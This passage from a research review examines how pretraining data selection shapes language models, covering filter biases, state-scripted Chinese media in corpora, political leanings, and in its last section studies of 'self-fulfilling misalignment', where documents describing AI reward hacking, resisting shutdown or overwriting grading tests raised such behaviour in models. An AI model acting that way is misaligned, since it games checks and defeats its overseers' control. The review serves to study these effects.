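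The developers used another set of experiments to decide how many tokens each topic supplies. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predict test results from the proportions, and looked for the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture contained far more science and software text than the crawl does. The tests covered maths, programming and question answering, and none rewarded a fair spread of opinion, so the amount of political text in the mixture and its left-right balance are by-products.

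The final corpus gives the sources very different treatment:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average copies | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 6.9% |
| Web pages about maths | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 2.6% |
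| Papers in LaTeX format | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 | 0.04% |

Pages about maths get eight times as many copies as ordinary web pages. Wikipedia no longer has the extra weight OpenAI gave it for GPT-3, since OLMo 3 processes only about two thirds of the available text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar priorities for the company's first open model, with curation designed to preserve text on science, maths and code.

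Midtraining changes the proportions again. Ordinary web pages make up only about 27 percent of OLMo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens, and much of the rest is text that other language models wrote. One dataset of questions and answers, which a model wrote from Wikipedia passages, supplies 3 billion tokens, more than the original articles supplied in pretraining. Another 5.9 billion tokens are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from discussions in academic Reddit forums. This gives debates on those forums a route into the last and most selective part of pretraining that the parents' association lacks.

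An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a newspaper and a network of parents' forums each have one million pages. Common Crawl collects 60 percent of the newspaper's pages, half of those pass the filters, and the developers use each one twice. For the forums, the crawler collects 6 percent, a tenth of those pass, and each appears once. The weight of a source, per page it has published, is then

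$$\text{weight}=\text{share crawled}\times\text{share kept}\times\text{number of copies}$$

This gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6 for the newspaper and 0.06 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.006 for the forums. The model processes 600,000 newspaper pages and 6,000 forum pages. No one chose this hundredfold difference, which arose because Common Crawl was trying to avoid spam and the developers were trying to improve test scores. Real differences may be smaller, because the filters remove many pages from some sites that the crawl covers well.

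### Whose writing the filters remove

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a replica of GPT-3's quality filter on articles from US high school newspapers. The articles share a genre, and each school's postcode indicates how wealthy and educated its area is. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the study found that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The filter may be reacting partly to subject matter, because schools in different areas write about different things. *AboutMe* (2024) studied whom filters affect, using the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. The review cites it as evidence that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

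Filtering can also affect which dialects a model reads. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. They found it in 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, and in 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu. They then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans, and 13 filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using formal writing as an example does not always lead a filter to score the dialect lower.

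These results depend on a classifier that was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked texts from C4 and found features of the dialect in only 45 percent of those the classifier rated 50 to 60 percent likely to contain it, and in 23 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of filters used texts rated above 80 percent, so some may have scored low because they were junk. Even so, much of what gets through represents the dialect badly. The native speakers judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found its features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

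The people a text mentions also affect whether filters remove it. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to Common Crawl samples and counted how many mentions of people in the public database Wikidata each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier of the fastText type | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality, with Wikipedia as the good example | 15.1% | 12.7% |
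| Quality, with WebText as the good example | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The paper concludes that filtering affects women most. This holds for most of the filters aimed at harmful content, but the quality filters removed more mentions of men and far more text overall. A pipeline that used both kinds could well end up with a larger share of mentions of women than the crawl had. As the last two rows show, replacing Wikipedia with WebText as the source of good examples roughly tripled the losses.

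Word lists handle context especially poorly. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list used for C4 had flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These are not removal rates for ordinary text, because the set contained only flagged sentences. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters are probably right more often on typical text.

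### Removing harmful knowledge

Some developers want a model never to learn certain things, such as how to make a weapon. The usual alternative is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can download an open-weight model and undo that training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the pretraining data is a safeguard that is harder to tamper with, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge to recover. An attacker would have to teach it. A filtered model that can search the web may still find the missing information and use it in an answer.

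Removing harmful text can also weaken a model's useful abilities. According to Stranisci and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that filtering out toxic text reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that this filtering made models worse at recognizing toxic text, which is a problem if they are used as moderators.

The filters also miss a lot. Stranisci and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged and ran them through three guardrail models, which companies use to block unsafe content in chatbots. Each guardrail classified between 1.5 and 4.2 percent of the sentences as unsafe. Llama Guard flagged sentences mostly for privacy and intellectual property, which the filters are not designed to detect. The guardrails are an imperfect standard, since the two students would have kept 91 percent of the sentences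 the guardrails flagged.

Outsiders often cannot find out what developers remove from training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering for harmful content in those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. Other reports describe it in only a sentence or two.

Developers can have a language model rewrite a text instead of deleting it. Nvidia did this for its Nemotron-CC corpus to get more use out of pages with low quality scores. When the Allen Institute tried the rewritten versions, only the question-and-answer pairs improved its model, and the other kinds did worse than natural text. Rewriting tends to change the style of a text more than its claims. *Deep Ignorance* includes a prompt for turning a scientific document into a lecture while keeping all the technical terms, numbers and findings. In a test by Graf and colleagues,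 about two thirds of planted claims survived rewriting.

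## How the make-up of a corpus shows in political answers

Filtering and mixing determine how much text of each kind a model processes. Two groups have studied whether this mix shows in the model's political answers. Waight and colleagues traced text from a single source, the Chinese state, through newspapers and training data to chatbots' answers. Ceron and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning documents in whole corpora and compared the totals with the opinions of models trained on those corpora. Waight's group ran an experiment, which provides stronger evidence about cause and effect, but Ceron's group examined far more of the training data.

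### State-scripted text in a web corpus

China's Publicity Department scripts some of the articles in the country's newspapers. In a May 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

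They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, which contains 189 million Chinese documents. The similarity of two documents was

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

where $A$ and $B$ list how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two texts. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two pages with 500 different sequences each reach that score if they share 100 of them. So does a web page with 2,500 sequences that contains the whole of a news item with 100. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6 percent of them and the other in 94.8 percent.

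About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3.28 to 23.98 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Most of the matching pages share passages with the state's articles, or official phrases that have become the standard way to write about a subject, rather than reprinting whole articles. Only 12 percent came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.6 percent of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten domains with the most matches include Xinhua, the state news agency, but also a biotech company, a machinery maker and a site for reading novels. Blocking every Chinese government and news site on the researchers' list would therefore remove only about an eighth of the matching pages, though the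 list is probably incomplete.

The paper reports that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares text found anywhere on the web with pages from one domain. Searching for Wikipedia's wording in the same way gives a fairer comparison. The researchers found that wording in 0.13 percent of the documents, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1, still a large difference.

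### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Outsiders cannot search the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could finish phrases from memory. They picked 1,000 sequences of 20 words that are typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words. A phrase counted as memorized if the model's continuation was a near copy of the real ending, with an edit distance below 0.4. (The edit distance is the number of characters one would have to change, add or delete, divided by the length of the longer text.)

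Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. They completed them at least as often as phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Many of those phrases are also boilerplate, such as notices that a site does not endorse the articles it reprints.

Many of the state phrases are slogans, which a model could have learned from a company's press release or a student's essay. The researchers therefore ran a harder test with random three-sentence passages from articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that the developers trained on whole articles, though it gives no estimate of how many.

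### Adding the text to a model

Finding text in a corpus does not show that it affects a model's answers. The ideal test would be to train two large models whose corpora differ only in that text, but this is too expensive. Researchers can instead take a finished model and train it further on the text, a cheaper method called continued pretraining.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained small, older models further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to political statements generally moved a little towards the leaning of the text. Ceron and colleagues count the paper among several showing that researchers can shift a model's politics slightly.

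Waight and colleagues further trained three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained the first on scripted news, the second on other articles from the same state-controlled press that were similar in broad topic, year and length, and the third on random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that overlapped with state-coordinated media. They then gave all three the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. Finally, they used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training.

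After 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. With the settings the researchers used, 6,400 articles come to at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The answers to two of the questions, asked in Chinese, show the differences after 64,000 documents:

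| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct severely |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Random web pages | Yes | Yes, in a multi-party system |

Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general. Training on the random web pages even led the model to make a less accurate claim about multi-party elections than training on the state-controlled news did. The difference between the two kinds of news is the best evidence that scripting itself matters. But the articles were matched only by broad topics such as "business and finance", so the scripted ones may have discussed the government more.

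The experiment probably exaggerates how much the same articles would affect a commercial model. A model's weights reflect recent training more strongly than earlier training, and here the Chinese articles came just before the short post-training. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset them. The results held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, but the effect weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. A commercial developer that does a lot of post-training in Chinese might weaken it further.

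The extra training also affected answers in other languages, especially those that share written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. Answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese changed most, those in Korean changed somewhat less, and English answers also changed somewhat. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

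### The same question in two languages

The blind comparison described earlier tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. Nine readers chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, although readers clearly preferred the Chinese version on some of those questions and the English version on others.

When a language model judged the answers, the gap was larger in more capable models. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 68.8 percent of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

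The gap remained when the researchers repeated the test with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in the WildChat logs concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users requested a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and in 30 percent they sought information or an opinion. A slant in the essays could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

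A similar gap exists for factual claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. It concluded that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to be exposed to such claims. But some of the chatbots search the web, so the difference may come from the pages they found rather than training.

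### Other explanations for the gap

People in many countries may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. Chinese text would then lead models to give more favourable answers about China even if nobody controlled the press. The Llama experiment partly tests this explanation, because the random web pages had a smaller effect than the scripted news. But those pages also came from a censored internet, so they do not show what Chinese text would look like without state control.

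Censorship may be as important as scripting. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained simple language models on Chinese Wikipedia and on Baidu's censored encyclopedia. The two sets associated words such as "democracy" with quite different adjectives. Waight and colleagues treat censorship as part of the same system of media control, but their experiment measures only the effect of adding text, and nobody can train a model on articles that censorship prevented people from writing.

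Post-training could also produce a gap if a developer gave a model different examples in different languages, or if the model refused to answer more often in one of them. The original audits sent refusals to the judge along with the other answers. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, a refusal typically loses to a substantive answer. A model that refused more often in English would therefore have looked more favourable to China in Chinese, even if its opinions were the same in both languages.

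To deal with translation more thoroughly, the researchers translated each answer into the other language and had the judge compare every pair twice, once entirely in English and once entirely in Chinese. This hid each answer's original language and averaged out errors that occurred in only one direction of translation. It could not correct for differences between the English and Chinese questions. For example, the Chinese word for "dictatorship" may be less negative than the English one, so a favourable answer in Chinese could be a smaller concession.

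### Thirty-seven countries

Comparing many languages helps separate these explanations. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, excluding China, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with each country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders.

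Answers in the national language favoured the government more in countries where the press was less free. In the freest countries, such as Sweden and Estonia, they were about as favourable as answers in English, or slightly less so. This is evidence against simple patriotism as the explanation, since patriotism should make Swedish answers about Sweden more favourable than English ones. Language size is also an unlikely explanation, because Estonian is a small language too.

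The pattern might still have arisen because English-language journalists are especially critical of authoritarian governments, which would make the answers in other languages look favourable by contrast. The results held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish, but much of the Spanish-language press is critical of such governments too. Replacing English with Chinese was a harder test because China's state media tend to defend other authoritarian governments. In that comparison, the pattern held for three of the four models but not for Claude 3 Sonnet.

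Another check used questions about China and the United States in each of the 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, as it should if the local press is responsible. But in languages from countries with less press freedom, the answers about China were somewhat more favourable than in English. That could reflect friendlier coverage of China in those countries or something else about how the models handle these languages.

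The comparison is still a correlation across a small number of countries, only ten of which are in the two lowest categories of press freedom. The six in the lowest category are India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam, while the freest six are all Nordic or Baltic, and these groups differ in wealth, history and much else. The gap was also much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians. The slope does not depend on propaganda alone, because a free press publishes a lot of criticism of its own government, which would lower the scores of countries like Sweden even if no government scripted articles.

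### Newer models

The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the researchers reran the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across the 37 countries and China. All the newer models still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

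The replication improved on two weak points of the original. *Cross-National Audit* reports that six judges from several developers scored most of the newer models, instead of one judge from the same company as the model being tested. The researchers also left out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed a third of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5. The pattern remained, so refusals cannot be the main reason for it.

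Messing also reports that the newer models complete far more of the state's phrases from memory. Some of that increase may come from the method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They then looked for the phrase's ending anywhere in the output, so a longer output had more chances to match. These changes matter less when comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases in the same model, and in that comparison the rates for state phrases were again equal or higher.

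A gap between languages can miss influence that affects both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows only a small gap because it is very favourable to China in English as well. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares answers from different models in a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. If two models have strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability that a judge finds the first one's answer more favourable is

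$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Messing found official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers. Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so it is hard to separate the effect of the developer's choices from that of Chinese text on the web. Such regulation is a weaker explanation for the gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes those gaps more informative about the training data.

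### Free text and lost labels

Waight and colleagues argue that the economics of the web favour this kind of influence. Governments want people to read their material, so state media often publish it without a paywall. Independent newspapers need the income from paywalls, and some are suing AI companies or blocking their crawlers. As less independent journalism is available for training, state media could make up a larger share of the data, even if governments publish no more than before.

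None of the six studies tests this part of the argument. Testing it would require comparing corpora from before and after newspapers restricted access to their articles, or training models with and without the missing journalism. The small share of matches from known government and news sites also suggests that copying by other sites matters more than whether the original is free, although free articles are presumably easier to copy. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about the sources that chatbots cite when they search. Search is a different route from training data, and a paywall can affect an answer through it immediately.

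Readers of the *People's Daily* know whose newspaper it is, but an answer that a model writes from its weights doesn't identify its sources. The researchers call this "laundering" because it separates the government's message from the government. Often the source is already obscured before the text is crawled, because a company's site or a forum has repeated the official wording as its own. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models this way. They wanted to shape public opinion at home, and influencing models was a side effect, whereas covert campaigns now target chatbots deliberately.

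### Left and right in whole corpora

The effect of state media is unusually clear. Most political text on the web comes from many writers who disagree with one another, so its effect is harder to trace. To study it, Ceron and colleagues measured the overall balance of opinion in the training data of three open models whose corpora do not overlap. Their paper first appeared in September 2025 and has since been revised.

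They drew random samples from five datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and took the whole of a sixth, the preference pairs from OLMo 3's post-training. This gave them about 1.4 million English documents. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" included everything that had nothing to do with politics. A further model determined whether the political documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration. The parents' association's page would count as support for an expanded welfare state. The stance of a corpus on a policy is

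$$S=\frac{n_{\text{support}}-n_{\text{oppose}}}{n_{\text{support}}+n_{\text{oppose}}}$$

so it runs from −1 to 1, like the stance of a model. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the two across the eight policies.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
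| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere. The average correlation is 0.88, though Pythia's result is not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers. The researchers also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found a strong correlation between training data and models' views on issues that had come before the US Supreme Court.

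The classifier's mistakes make the ratios uncertain. On a test set of US news articles, it recognized 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. It also labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as political. Ordinary web pages should be easier to recognize as neutral than news articles, but they outnumber political pages in Dolma 3 by about 16 to 1. Even a low error rate could therefore account for much of the 6 percent that the classifier labelled political. A simpler check, which counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in three of the pretraining and midtraining datasets.

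The correlations are less impressive than they look. Each is based on only eight points, so the margins of error are wide, and for Falcon 2 the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of policies also makes a high correlation likely, because the left usually favours four of them and the right usually favours the other four. If a corpus scored 0.6 on each of the first four and −0.2 on each of the others, and a model scored 0.2 and −0.9, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though their views were far from identical. A correlation near 0.9 may therefore show little more than that the corpus and the model both lean left.

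The comparison also cannot show that a model got its views from its own corpus. The stances of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's opinions would probably match Pythia's training data about as well as Falcon's own. A more convincing test would need corpora that lean in different directions. Curation seems to change the strength of a stance more than its direction. The less curated datasets, the Pile and RefinedWeb, differ significantly from the two OLMo 3 datasets on foreign and economic policy, but all four lean the same way.

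The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leans left much more strongly. The example dialogues have a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight policies. Since post-training comes last, a small amount of skewed text there could have a large effect. Users cannot tell from an assistant's left-leaning answers whether the leaning came from the web or from the developer's choice of dialogues.

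OLMo 3 offers some evidence of where the political leaning begins, because its developers released the model at each stage of training. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, and post-training mainly changed how strongly. That suggests the leaning began in pretraining. But base models give weak and inconsistent answers to political questions, and OLMo 3 is the only one of the three models with public data for every stage. Post-training the same base model in several ways, with different political balances, would show how much each stage contributes.

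### What makes the effect large

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a great deal of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has few other sources. Chinese state media meet the first two conditions easily. They meet the third only in part, because models are trained on much less Chinese than English, but the Chinese-language web is still vast.

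The influence of a body of text depends on how much other text covers the same subject. State-coordinated wording appears in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents overall, but in up to 24 percent of those that mention certain political subjects, on which there is far less independent writing. The left-leaning text in Ceron's corpora has a smaller advantage. Dolma 3 contains 177 left-leaning documents for every 100 right-leaning ones, and the two groups often cover different subjects. The left-leaning documents focus more on minority rights and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones on taxes, gun laws and Christianity.

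Consistent official wording is easier for models to memorize because its phrases occur more often. Deduplication can miss this repetition, since a page that shares only a fifth of its five-word sequences with an official article is well below the usual threshold for a near duplicate. The researchers found 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX, which had already been deduplicated.

To test the importance of language without involving propaganda, Waight and colleagues used childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries publish in fixed wording and other sites repeat. The researchers asked three models, in the languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive each dose, then examined the 487 doses for which the official age differs from the American one. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own answer 8 percent of the time when the country is home to 60 percent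 of its language's speakers, and 16.8 percent of the time when it is home to 98 percent.

Health ministries had roughly twice as much influence on the models' answers when their country had its own language, but the models still usually followed a foreign ministry. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age between 51 and 69 percent of the time, even though the question was in the country's own language.

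## How writing about AI affects the models trained on it

A web corpus also contains a lot of text about AI, from research papers on deceptive models to films about machines that turn on their makers. If a model draws on this text when playing an AI assistant, warnings that AI systems will deceive people could make the model slightly more likely to do so. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a March 2025 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner.

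The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, a base model can continue text in the voice of many characters, and a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" narrows the choice to those that fit. Second, the model must apply statements from its training data even when the prompt does not repeat them, which researchers call out-of-context learning. Suppose a model was trained on many articles reporting that AI systems resist shutdown. If a prompt later casts it as an AI system that a company is about to replace, it may write a reply that resists, even though the prompt does not mention those articles.

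In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early test of the idea, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on invented documents about Claude. Some documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Others said that Claude never did this, and none of the documents showed an example of it. In the largest model, the documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking raised the rate of it from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the others lowered it to 3.5 percent. Realistic post-training then removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but some smaller ones remained.

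### Models trained on different accounts of AI

Hu and colleagues started from models that had already been through pretraining. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining itself, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Their four main models differed in what the training data contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model had ordinary web text.
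- The filtered model had the same text without most of its discussion of AI. A blocklist also removed text about menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other pages.
- The third model had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that choose a misaligned action. These made up about 1 percent of the total.
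- The fourth had the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems that choose the aligned action.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents in forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The models based these documents on 2,671 of the 4,174 forced-choice scenarios described earlier, writing about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks, had no matching documents.

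The researchers also trained some models with synthetic text only in midtraining, and others with it only in a short final stage of continued pretraining. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives this rate for the scenarios with matching documents, after post-training and with a standing instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

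| Training text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misalignment text at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
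| Alignment text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Alignment text at the end only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is the only result here about text that people actually put on the web. It suggests that the text removed by the filter leads a model to make worse choices. It does not show that stories about evil AI are the cause, because the blocklist also removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI and anything else that matched its terms.

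The unfiltered model's 45 percent is also close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and this model had the strongest bias towards one position. Part of the other models' improvement may therefore come from responding to the scenario at all. The scores of 67 and 74 percent are more convincing evidence that documents can change a model's choices, because guessing would not produce scores so far above 50.

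### Why good examples worked better than filtering

Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, while adding examples of AI behaving well lowered it to 9 percent, even with all the unfavourable text left in. Tice and colleagues note that their aligned documents often describe an AI system that considers the harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and rejects it. The filtered model lacked such examples because its training data contained little or no text about how AI systems behave when the stakes are high. Its answers on personality tests were also closer to random than those of the other models.

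Combining filtering with added alignment text worked slightly better in the base models. A filtered model with alignment text throughout chose the misaligned action in 4 percent of scenarios, with or without matching documents. But most of the benefit came from the added text. This helps developers, who can write new documents much more easily than they can find every unwelcome story in a corpus.

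The researchers also tried midtraining on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These had far less effect than the documents based on the scenarios. One reason may be that a novel is mostly plot and scenery. Another may be that the successful documents resembled the test, which would make the main result less impressive. Testing on scenarios without matching documents only partly addresses this concern, because the same language model wrote them in the same two-option format and on similar themes.

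### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The model with alignment text throughout still chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. On the scenarios without matching documents, the figures were 7 and 31 percent.

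The model that had misalignment text throughout ended up at 21 percent, better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. But the models whose misalignment text came late finished at 42 and 43 percent, worse than the unfiltered model.

In the base models, alignment text added late in training had the largest effect, although the late stages used only about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount spread throughout training. The order was less clear after post-training. Without the standing instruction, the model given alignment text throughout training scored 13 percent, compared with 15 percent for the model given it at the end and 24 percent for the model given it in midtraining. A developer could evidently get much of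 the benefit without repeating the expensive part of pretraining.

The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell slightly, from 49 percent to 45 percent with alignment text throughout training and to 47 percent when the text came late in training. Most of the drop was on tests of everyday reasoning. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

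In the paper's comparison with ordinary models, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13 percent, given the same standing instruction but without these documents added to their training. Both score much higher than Tice's models on most standard tests. The synthetic documents therefore brought a weak model to about the same rate of misaligned choices that stronger models of similar size reach by other means.

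### A test on a larger model

These results may not apply to commercial assistants. Tice's models were small and had no reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and is now a large part of the work at leading labs. The tests also used forced choices, which are very different from a long task with access to a company's email.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of this directly. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's aligned documents and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems, but received no safety training.

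On Tice's own scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order. All three scored much better than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook scenarios.

The results were different in tests that resembled real use. In chat tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's rules, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

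OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. That would also fit the odd result for Tice's third model. If this is right, whether a document discusses alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in it behaves well. But OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of one kind of document, at one point in training, so other documents might still work.

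### Documents about a model's character

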